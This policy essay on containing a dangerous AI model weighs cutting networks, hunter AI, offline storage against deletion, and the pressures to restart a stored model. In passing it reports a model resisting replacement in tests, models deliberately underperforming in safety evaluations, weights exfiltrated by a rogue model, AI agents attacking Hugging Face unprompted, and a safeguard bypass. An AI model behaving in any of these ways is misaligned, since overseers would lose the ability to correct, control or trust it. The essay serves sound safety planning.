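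- Physically disconnect the places where networks meet, of which there are more than a thousand, along with some 600 undersea cables, some of them still in planning. Hitting the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the main cable groups would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private lines would remain.

Any of these would also cut off the people trying to respond, and would seriously harm payments, traffic control and other services. Even if it worked completely, it would only confine the AI to the machines it already occupied, and somebody would still have to remove it from each of them.

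The last option is to use AI against AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the hostile AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would track it down and delete it. The hunter might need as much independence as its target to keep up, and people could lose control of it too. The hunter would have a clear advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the hostile AI had to steal from scattered machines. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative.

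Vermeer's assessment is preliminary and concerns a situation nobody has seen. For each option, he names conditions for success that are hard to meet even for a government willing to accept enormous damage. He concludes that prevention and planning with other countries matter most. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A developer has a strong reason to disconnect storage early, because disconnecting drives that turn out to be harmless would lose some work and revenue, which is trivial next to the damage from any of Vermeer's options.

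### How much time isolation buys

Even a perfect disconnection contains only one set of weights. The people who trained the model know how to do it again, and could unless someone also secures the training code and data. Other developers are working on similar systems and don't need the drive. Isolation therefore only delays the arrival of a similar system, and the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones gives a rough idea of how long.

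*Open-weight models*, a page from the research organisation Epoch AI, reported in May that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This is slightly longer than an earlier Epoch AI estimate of three months. The four-month figure is based on the organisation's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score.

AISI measured hacking ability separately and published its results in July. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and a set of simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

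| What the test measured | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Open models generally | About 7 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
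| Long simulated attack (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |

For most of 2025, AISI had found that open models lagged closed ones by six to ten months on hacking, so open models were catching up. It warned that this might not continue, because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April 2026. A later test suggests the warning was justified. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart evaluated Kimi K3 and found it better at offensive hacking than GLM-5.2, but far behind the leading American models. They compared test scores, which don't translate directly into months.

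These lags are an uncertain guide to how soon others would match an isolated model. They are measured between public releases, and a developer might isolate a model months before it would have released it, which would make the wait for an open equivalent longer. But rival companies with closed models are probably closer behind than the open developers are, and one of them could reach the same capability first. Isolation may also slow some followers, because nobody can collect outputs from a model that isn't running. Kryś and colleagues list distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, among the ways that capabilities spread.

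When the capability reappears in an open model, it may also be cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' list prices, the same run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

A delay of a few months is worth having if people use it to prepare. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to act before attackers have equally capable ones without safeguards. Offline storage interferes with this, because defenders can't use a stored model to find and fix software flaws. They would have to spend those months working with weaker models, or persuade somebody to let them run the dangerous one in isolation.

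## Should a dangerous model be kept offline or destroyed?

Once staff have disconnected every known copy and wiped the spares, someone has to decide whether to keep the last drive. No developer is publicly known to have faced this decision with a dangerous frontier model. The debate consists of a promise by Anthropic to keep its old models, one mathematician's objection, and a few replies to him. The other evidence is indirect. It comes from governments' decades-long dispute over the last known smallpox samples, official guidance on erasing data, and an American settlement that made a company delete its models.

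### Anthropic's promise

The promise dates from 4 November 2025 and appears in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). The company undertook to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It had ordinary retirement in mind. Serving many models at once is expensive, so Anthropic withdraws old ones, and it wanted to be able to bring them back. It gave four reasons:

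- Some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival, by ethical means where it could, but took harmful actions when the test left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement practices will give models less cause for this.
- Some users prefer a particular old model.
- Researchers want to compare old models with new ones.
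- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative reason.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. It has not been taken offline. Paying subscribers can still use it, and developers can request access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

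If the retired model is dangerous, the second reason no longer applies, because nobody would offer the model to the public. The third becomes much stronger, since researchers have more to learn from a model that went wrong than from one that became outdated. The other two are harder to judge.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects future models to learn how developers treated earlier ones and to act accordingly, so he wants developers to build up a record of cooperating. If he is right, a policy of deleting only the dangerous models gives a model that wants to survive a reason to hide its abilities during safety tests.

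It isn't clear how much models care about this, or whether storage would satisfy them. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. But the essay is about withdrawal from service, which happens to stored and deleted models alike. When Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it, the model was mostly neutral. Several people whom Mowshowitz quotes think an outside interviewer would have heard something different, though he doubts that either version is the model's "real" view.

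Even people who want to keep the weights disagree about whether the model's welfare is a reason to do so. Mowshowitz also quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who fully supports archiving models but dismisses the idea that they have morally relevant preferences as science fiction. The case for keeping the weights therefore doesn't depend on welfare. If models do have interests, storing them offline instead of destroying them leaves open the possibility of doing right by them later. But anyone deciding what to do with a dangerous model must weigh that possibility against the lives of the people the model might harm.

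### What investigators would lose

The best argument for keeping a dangerous model is that its weights are evidence after an incident. Anthropic's list hardly develops this argument and mentions research on past models only in general terms.

Logs record what the model did on one occasion. With the weights, investigators can rerun the scenario in isolation, change one detail, and see whether the behavior changes. They can also examine the model's internal calculations as it runs and check whether a proposed safeguard would have stopped it. Later, they may have questions that nobody thought of at the time. For example, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look at only one week of the Hugging Face incident. A later investigator who wanted to know whether the model would have behaved the same way in June would learn more from the model than from the logs alone.

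The original is also valuable if somebody has stolen a copy. Defenders can use it to find out what the stolen model can do and which defences work against it. They can also compare it with a suspicious model found elsewhere. If the thief has trained the copy further, its checksum will no longer match the recorded one, so investigators need the original weights for the comparison.

A developer could destroy the weights but keep the logs, the test results and a detailed report. That would preserve what investigators had already learned, but it would be a poor substitute for keeping the weights if they didn't yet understand why the model had behaved as it did. After a serious incident, they probably wouldn't understand this for some time.

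### Häggström's objection

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts that the four reasons make a considerable case for keeping ordinary models. His objection concerns the exception for dangerous ones. He has little faith in the tests that developers run before release, partly because a capable model may deliberately underperform in them. He also points out that people have kept finding new abilities in models for months after release.

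He therefore imagines somebody discovering that a model Anthropic has had in service for some time is extremely good at building biological weapons, at hacking or at improving itself. He says the company must be able to stop it at once, and suggests data centres with gasoline in the sprinklers. If the danger is severe enough, he argues, keeping the weights may be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could exfiltrate them. He thinks Anthropic should then break its promise. Because he finds such a situation plausible, he concludes that the company should not have made the promise at all.

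Offline storage removes part of this risk, leaving only the risk from people, including anyone a related model persuades to fetch the drive. The argument against keeping a dangerous model is therefore strong if the model is on ordinary company servers, but much weaker if it is in a well-guarded safe. Anthropic could lock the weights in such a safe without breaking its promise, because it never said how it would store them. But it would break the promise if it later destroyed them because it no longer trusted the safe.

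Haggstrom also rejects the first of Anthropic's reasons on principle. He says that people who adopt a policy because they fear how an AI will react to the opposite one should never have deployed that AI. This is sensible advice before a release, but it doesn't help much in his own example, where the developer discovers the danger only after the model has been in use for months.

### Has Anthropic added an exception?

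By October 2026, Anthropic had not added an exception for dangerous models to its published commitment. But it includes a general exception in its "constitution" for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. As of November 2026, Anthropic says there that it will keep the weights "except in extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete them. It also says it will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist.

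A model that could help kill thousands of people would seem to be an extreme case, but Anthropic doesn't say so, and its only example of an extreme case is one in which somebody else makes the decision. The plan to preserve weights beyond the company's own life also seems riskier for a dangerous model, because the weights might have to change hands during a bankruptcy, when the people who guarded them are looking for other jobs. Mowshowitz had asked for roughly this arrangement, with others taking over the weights and holding them until it was safe to release them.

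The promise may not cover some dangerous models. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The promise covers a model that is never released only if the company puts it to significant internal use. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise and still delete an unreleased model that it had tested briefly and found alarming.

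The promise is also revocable. Anthropic abandoned several earlier safety commitments when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing and releasing models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that walking back a promise does harm even when the promise was a mistake, because people relied on it and will trust the next one less. His account of how models learn implies that models would also learn of the reversal. A narrow exception for severe danger, announced in advance, would avoid most of that harm. It would still give models a reason to look harmless, but any developer that withdraws dangerous models already does that.

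### When the law requires deletion

Anthropic's example of a legal duty has a precedent. In 2021 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, finalised a settlement with Everalbum, which developed the photo app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition for most users without asking them, and had kept the photos and videos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and videos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using users' uploads.

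The law firm Perkins Coie's *Everalbum Settles FTC Claims Alleging Deceptive Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) calls the requirement that Everalbum delete its models unprecedented. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, Everalbum also had to submit a compliance report after a year, and the FTC said it would make the report public.

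The case is useful because it shows that a company can be made to give up a trained model, separately from the data used to train it, but it is a weak precedent for a dangerous model. The regulator acted because Everalbum had allegedly deceived its customers, and nobody claimed that the models could hurt anyone if they escaped. A company that missed one copy of a face-recognition model would be violating the order, whereas a missed copy of a model that can design weapons could kill people, and a report written by the company a year later would not prevent that.

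### A vault, with or without an end date

Most replies to Häggström's essay proposed a middle course. One reader suggested storing the model in an air-gapped, maximum-security facility, where safety researchers could analyze it for a time to find out why it had behaved as it did. The reader added that the facility might set a date for deleting the model permanently, after which nobody would have to worry about theft. Another person wanted to encrypt the weights, etch them on quartz glass and bury them under heavy stone indefinitely.

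Researchers have to run a model to dissect its behavior, so the first facility would sometimes run a model in isolation, with all the trouble that a live model can cause. The buried glass is purely offline storage, which is much safer, but nobody learns anything from it until somebody digs it up.

Häggström accepted that a vault might make sense in some circumstances. He wanted people to weigh what they could learn from the model against the chance that somebody would steal, decrypt and deploy it, and he thought it would be bad if Anthropic's earlier promise distorted that judgement. This position is more moderate than his essay's, and more convincing, because it leaves the decision to people who know what the model can do and how secure the vault is.

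A developer that stores a dangerous model offline can still delete it later, but one that deletes it can reverse the decision only by paying to train the model again. This favors keeping the model at first, while investigators have the most to learn. The argument fails if the storage isn't secure, because a stolen model could cause a catastrophe that can't be undone. A developer that has just discovered an intruder in its network, or that can't say who has keys to the storage room, may do better to destroy the weights immediately.

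### What happened to the smallpox stocks

Smallpox is a precedent for storing something dangerous until a planned destruction date. The World Health Assembly, which sets policy for the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Two known stocks of the virus remained, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other at a Russian government laboratory. The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* reports that the WHO planned to destroy both in 1993, but delayed under pressure from the United States and other developed countries, which wanted to continue research in case the disease reappeared.

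In 1996 the World Health Assembly set a date for destroying the smallpox virus, according to Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?*, and then postponed it repeatedly. CIDRAP News (2006) reported that member states could not agree on a new date at the 2006 meeting and passed the question to the WHO's executive board.

By 2011 the two sides were known as "destructionists", who thought the world would be safer without the last smallpox virus, and "retentionists", who wanted more research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests, according to the health-policy organisation KFF. Iran led the countries that wanted to destroy the stocks at once. They argued, among other things, that the stocks could fall into the wrong hands and that the technology existed to make vaccines and antiviral drugs without the live virus, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Can Keep Smallpox*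 (2011). The United States and Russia wanted to wait five years before setting a date, and the World Health Assembly settled on three. It also repeated that the stocks should be destroyed once scientists had finished "crucial research", according to CIDRAP News' *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011).

The People's Health Movement (PHM), a campaign group that wants the virus destroyed, traced the dispute up to the papers for the 2024 Assembly. The Assembly was still deferring destruction and authorising research, even though its advisory committee had judged by 2019 that nobody needed the live virus to develop safer vaccines, beyond the studies already approved.

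This record is discouraging for any plan to store a dangerous model offline and delete it on a set date. Everyone agreed in principle that the virus should eventually be destroyed, but those who wanted to keep it never had to argue against that, because they only needed another few years' delay each time. The two countries that held the virus were also the leading advocates of keeping it. A developer that holds its own dangerous model would be in a similar position when the deletion date arrived.

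The record of the storage itself is more encouraging, because no smallpox outbreak has occurred since eradication. But in 2014, workers found forgotten vials of the virus outside the official stocks, in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, where they had been for decades. These vials would have survived even if the WHO had destroyed both official stocks in 1993 as planned.

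Model weights differ from smallpox stocks in several ways. Anyone with access can copy the weights perfectly in minutes, whereas growing more virus takes a laboratory and trained staff. Copying is also harder to detect than the theft of a vial, which a daily count may reveal, because a copied drive looks the same as before. Destroying the weights achieves less than destroying the virus, because the developer can retrain the model and competitors may build its equal anyway. This last difference is only one of degree, since virologists might be able to rebuild smallpox from its published genome.

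Another difference is that stored smallpox becomes more dangerous over time, because countries stopped routine vaccination after eradication and fewer people are immune each year. A stored model probably becomes less dangerous as defenders fix the software flaws it could exploit. A long delay is therefore less alarming for a model than for smallpox, though it also reduces what researchers can still learn from the model.

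### How a small yearly risk adds up

A vault that is fairly safe in any one year may not be safe over decades. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each year there is a 2 percent chance that somebody restarts the stored model and causes serious harm, and that this chance stays the same and doesn't depend on earlier years. The chance that the model stays safely in the vault for a whole year is then 98 percent, and the chance of at least one harmful restart over a longer period is:

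- over 30 years: 1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45, or about 45 percent;
- over 5 years, with deletion at the end: 1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096, or just under 10 percent.

Nobody has measured the yearly rate for a stored model, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed chance of a harmful restart each year | Over 5 years, then deletion | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 14 percent |
| 2 percent | 10 percent | 45 percent |
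| 5 percent | 23 percent | 79 percent |

The middle column also assumes that the custodians delete the model on time. The WHO's original deadline for destroying the smallpox virus was 1993, but the virus was still in storage in 2024, 31 years later. If a model's deletion were delayed that long, the figure for the 2 percent case would exceed 47 percent, because the 5 years before the original deadline also count.

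The calculation also assumes that a harmful restart in year 25 is as bad as one in year 1. Suppose instead that the harm from a restart halves every year, as defences improve and similar models become common. With the same 2 percent yearly chance, about 97 percent of the expected harm falls in the first five years, so deleting the model after five years prevents little of it. If the harm doesn't shrink, deleting the model after five years removes nearly four-fifths of the 30-year risk.

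A deletion date is most valuable for a model whose danger lasts, such as one that can design a weapon with no good defence against it. If a model is dangerous mainly because it can find holes in this year's software, secure storage in the first year or two matters far more than the deletion date.

### How to destroy a model

Custodians who decide to destroy a model need a method that works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this job sanitisation, a process that makes access to data on a storage device infeasible for a given level of effort. NIST's current *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, issued in September 2025, refers readers to other standards for most technical details. The July draft of the same title (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) explains the methods more fully.

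Overwriting replaces the old data with something harmless. On a traditional hard drive, this usually prevents recovery even by a good laboratory. People used to repeat it, sometimes 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard say the extra passes add very little protection and advise using a stronger method instead. Overwriting works less well on flash memory, which most fast modern drives use. These drives spread data out to even out wear, and they have spare capacity that ordinary commands can't reach. In the draft's example, a drive offers its user 900 gigabytes but physically holds 1,024, and old data may remain in the other 124. Many drives have built-in commands that also erase these hidden areas, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them properly.

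Leftover fragments of a model probably matter less than fragments of most secrets, because a tenth of a model's weights won't run, while a tenth of a password list still contains working passwords. Relying on this would be rash, though, because a fragment might still save someone part of the work of training a replacement.

Physical destruction removes the doubt about hidden areas, if staff do it thoroughly. The draft's options are to disintegrate, burn, melt, pulverise or shred the device. But modern drives store data so densely that a fairly small piece can hold a lot of it, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding and pulverising for all but the least sensitive data. Shooting a hole through a drive, which they mention as an emergency measure, may leave parts of it readable. For a dangerous model, that leaves burning, melting or complete disintegration.

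The third method, cryptographic erasure, leaves the data on the drive but erases the encryption key. This takes seconds and makes the weights unreadable, provided they were encrypted before they were written to the drive. It may be the only workable option in cloud storage, where the customer can't get at the physical drives. It fails if anyone has kept a copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the weights, or if someone later breaks the encryption. According to NIST, the final guidance gives more detail than the 2014 edition on which keys qualify and how to erase them.

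All these methods assume the owner knows where the data is. Chandramouli and Hibbard treat finding it as a separate job, and warn that an organisation that hasn't done it will probably lose control of some of its media. They also urge organisations to check their record-keeping duties before erasing anything. After an incident with outside victims, a company that melts the drive in good faith may be destroying evidence that a court or regulator wants.

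Cryptographic erasure has an advantage over the other two methods because erasing the key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including copies that a thief took or that staff forgot. Melting a drive doesn't affect a copy in another building. A developer that hasn't decided whether to keep or destroy a model can prepare for both by encrypting the weights before they go into the vault and deleting all the unencrypted copies it can find.

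## What could lead people to switch an isolated model back on?

If a developer stores a dangerous model instead of destroying it, someone can restart it later. That person may face an attack the model could help stop, a military or commercial rival, lost revenue, users who want the model back, or engineers who say they have fixed it. Any of these could be a good reason to restart the model, but a sensible official who acts on one might still be wrong.

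There is no known case of an isolated model being restarted, so the evidence comes from related cases: two AI services that companies withdrew and brought back, a safety pledge that Anthropic dropped, a simulated crisis, and a Japanese nuclear plant. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the most useful case because nearly all the pressures to restart a model appeared within three weeks.

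### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is the public version. Its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, detect dangerous requests and divert them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

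Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the method got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the method to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The next day the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5 and a second model. A person close to the company says it had 90 minutes to comply. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

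The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before that. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix or withdraw the model. The person close to Anthropic says nobody had previously told the company of a national security threat. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) says the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. There were also reports that a group linked to China had gained access, but Nolan notes that it was unclear what evidence the government had.

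Anthropic objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but warned that if officials recalled every model with a fault like this, no developer could release anything new.

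On 14 June, a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (Stamos and colleagues, 2026). It had 126 signatures when SC Media counted. The signatories complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They also wrote that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding flaws, and that many signatories used other models for this every day. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, objected that these statements contradict each other, and that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. The statements can both be true, because a model can be the best without being uniquely good, but if the next best model was nearly as good, defenders had lost only the difference between the two.

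On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 organisations. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, but only to users the government had approved. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before.

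Anthropic suspended access to the models, but nobody isolated the weights. The order dealt only with who could use the models, and testers kept checking the safeguards while customers were locked out. People also disputed the danger throughout. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, while Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, cites Katie Moussouris, the only outside expert known to have seen Amazon's report, and concludes that there had been no jailbreak. The episode is good evidence of how quickly demands for a model's return build up, but much weaker evidence of what people would do if they all agreed that the model was dangerous.

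### An emergency the model could help with

The best argument for a restart would come during a cyberattack. An official might reason that the attackers already have a capable AI, that hospitals are turning patients away, and that the isolated model could find the flaw the attackers are using by morning. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned in August 2026 that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months, putting hospitals and water treatment plants at risk. It also said that AI was already helping defenders repair weaknesses that had accumulated for years.

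RAND's exercise with a simulated US National Security Council gives some idea of what officials would ask for. In the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, players first heard about a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones and infrastructure, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They learned only a week later in the game that rogue AI agents were responsible.

Players in every run wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but doubted that the government knew how. They also wanted a way to attack the rogue agents. In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI attacks would probably require AI, and asked for a plan to develop and deploy it quickly. Uncertainty about further attacks made players favor more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. People who think this way would be likely to approve restarting an isolated model.

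But nobody in the exercise had a dangerous model in storage, so the exercise can't show how many players would have used one. Only about a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials, including everyone in the fourth run. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The argument for an emergency restart could be wrong in several ways. The players' most pressing question was who had attacked, and a custodian would also need to know. If the attacker is a stolen copy of the stored model, restarting the original could add another system with the same faults to a network already in trouble. The stored model might also be little better than the ones defenders already have, so officials would need to compare them on the actual problem, as Anthropic did with the flaws in Amazon's report. Even a very capable model can't install its own repairs in a hospital that has no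 staff to test them. And if officials sent the model to hunt a hostile AI across the internet, they could lose control of it too, as Vermeer warned.

### The Oi reactors

Sometimes officials have to act on a forecast of an emergency. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japan's nuclear reactors went offline one after another, and by May 2012 none was running. Kansai Electric, the utility that serves Osaka and Kyoto, had gotten nearly half its electricity from nuclear power. A government panel forecast that in a hot August the utility would fall about 15 percent short of peak demand.

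Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda approved the restart of two reactors at the Oi plant in June, and the first started up on 1 July. The government had decided to replace its discredited nuclear regulator, but the new one didn't begin work until September. Ministers relied instead on stress tests and on provisional safety standards they had drawn up in the spring.

Demand that summer peaked roughly 10 percent below the forecast, largely because households and businesses saved electricity. That would have closed about two-thirds of the predicted shortfall. Power from neighbouring utilities might have covered the rest, so the region could perhaps have managed without Oi, with little power to spare. Noda couldn't have known in June how much electricity people would save, and no accident followed. His decision was defensible as a judgement about electricity, but he made it before the body meant to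 judge the reactors' safety existed.

The dispute over the time limit is a more worrying precedent for AI. Some local leaders, including the mayor of Osaka, wanted the reactors to run only for the summer. Noda refused, and they ran until September 2013. Officials who restart a dangerous model to defend against one attack could likewise leave it on, because there will always be another attack to prepare for.

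### Rivals

An official who fears a rival can argue that keeping a model in a safe protects nobody if a competitor or hostile state already has an equally capable one, and only weakens the country or company that holds back. Anthropic accepted a version of this argument in February 2026, but about developing its own models, not about a stored one.

Until then, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures to handle. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, which Anthropic replaced with more flexible responses. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the new policy, the company would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released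 one as good or better. Anthropic instead promised to publish safety roadmaps, along with risk reports that outsiders would review.

Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development because a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

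This argument is serious and may be correct. But it would apply equally to a promise to keep a particular model offline, and competitors are nearly always close behind. Anthropic had presented itself as more responsible than its rivals, and it gave up the pledge even though no emergency forced it to.

The company later showed more restraint than its policy required, with the November 2026 pause in releases that Eadicicco reported. By then, Anthropic had some reason to hope that it wouldn't be holding back alone, because in September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed Amodei's proposal to pace development (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The record since February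 suggests that willingness depends a good deal on what competitors do, which is a reason to take the option of requiring restraint seriously.

Claims about rivals are also hard to check. The security specialists' letter said it seemed likely that the Chinese government had AI capabilities beyond anything published, but offered no evidence. The claim may well be true, but an official who restarts a model because of such a guess accepts a known danger to match one that may not exist. If the rival's model is loose and can't be controlled, a second one could make things worse.

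Armed forces can put more pressure on a company than a competitor can. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Herrera and Nolan say no American business had been given that label before. The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use models already in service, but a company holding a powerful model in storage could face similar treatment if the military wanted it switched back on.

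### Revenue and loyal users

A company earns no money from a stored model. When the June directive arrived, Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to go public. Herrera and Nolan call the controls an existential threat to the company. That seems too strong for a suspension that lasted 19 days, though nobody knew at the time how long it would last.

An executive could fairly argue for restarting the model because its revenue pays for safety research and customers built products on it in good faith. But the company collects the revenue while outsiders may suffer the harm, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it, so executives are poor judges of when the risk is worth taking. They may also feel that a model that cost so much to train shouldn't go unused, but the company has already spent that money either way.

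Users quickly become attached to a service. Nolan reports that Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, but the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using it. French politicians took the withdrawal as proof that foreigners could cut off technology their country relied on.

OpenAI faced this kind of pressure in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users protested, some because the new model disrupted their work and others because they felt they had lost a companion. Within about a day, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. It stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

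OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o for being dangerous, so bringing it back broke no safety rule. The users' complaint was reasonable, because a company that takes away something people rely on without notice can hurt them in ways it didn't foresee. But their affection for the model was little evidence of whether it was good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much, and warmth was part of what many users missed. Later in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT running GPT-4o had encouraged him.

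The pressure to switch a model back on would be greatest if it had been in use for months before anyone discovered what it could do. Its users would remember a helpful product, and most would never have seen it do anything dangerous. A model that never left the laboratory would have no loyal users to ask for its return.

### The belief that the danger is fixed

An official may restart a model because engineers have repaired it, without knowingly taking a risk. Once the engineers have corrected the fault and the model has passed its tests, keeping it offline seems irrational. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said in June that the administration wanted to lift its restriction once Anthropic had patched the bypass.

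The repair to Fable 5 was real but narrow. The figure of over 99 percent refers to the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic itself says that it is probably impossible to make any model proof against every bypass. A low failure rate can also add up. If exactly 1 percent of attempts got through and each attempt were independent of the others, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with a probability of:

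1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63, or 63 percent.

Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic also monitors for misuse. Anthropic adds that when the classifier fails, the model may give information, but in too little detail to help an attacker. Even so, "blocked in 99 percent of cases" is less reassuring than it sounds when an attacker is patient.

Officials had better grounds than the patch alone. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about bypasses. Still, Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials initially demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can provide. Perhaps the officials learned that the danger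 was smaller than they had feared, or they relaxed their standard because the suspension was starting to cause serious problems. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what the company had to do to get even the partial approval of 26 June.

A model that had attacked other systems without being asked to would be harder to declare fixed. The Fable 5 classifier screens what people request, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not carrying out a user's request to attack it. Engineers would have to show that they had changed the model's own behavior, and good test results alone wouldn't prove that they had. The people most confident in the repair would probably be those who had worked on it for months and wanted it to succeed.

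### The cost of saying no

Refusing to restart a model during a real emergency can also be a mistake. The custodian may feel cautious but do more harm than good, and people may die as a result. Perez makes a related point about escalators, which anyone can stop with a button but which can injure riders if they halt for no reason.

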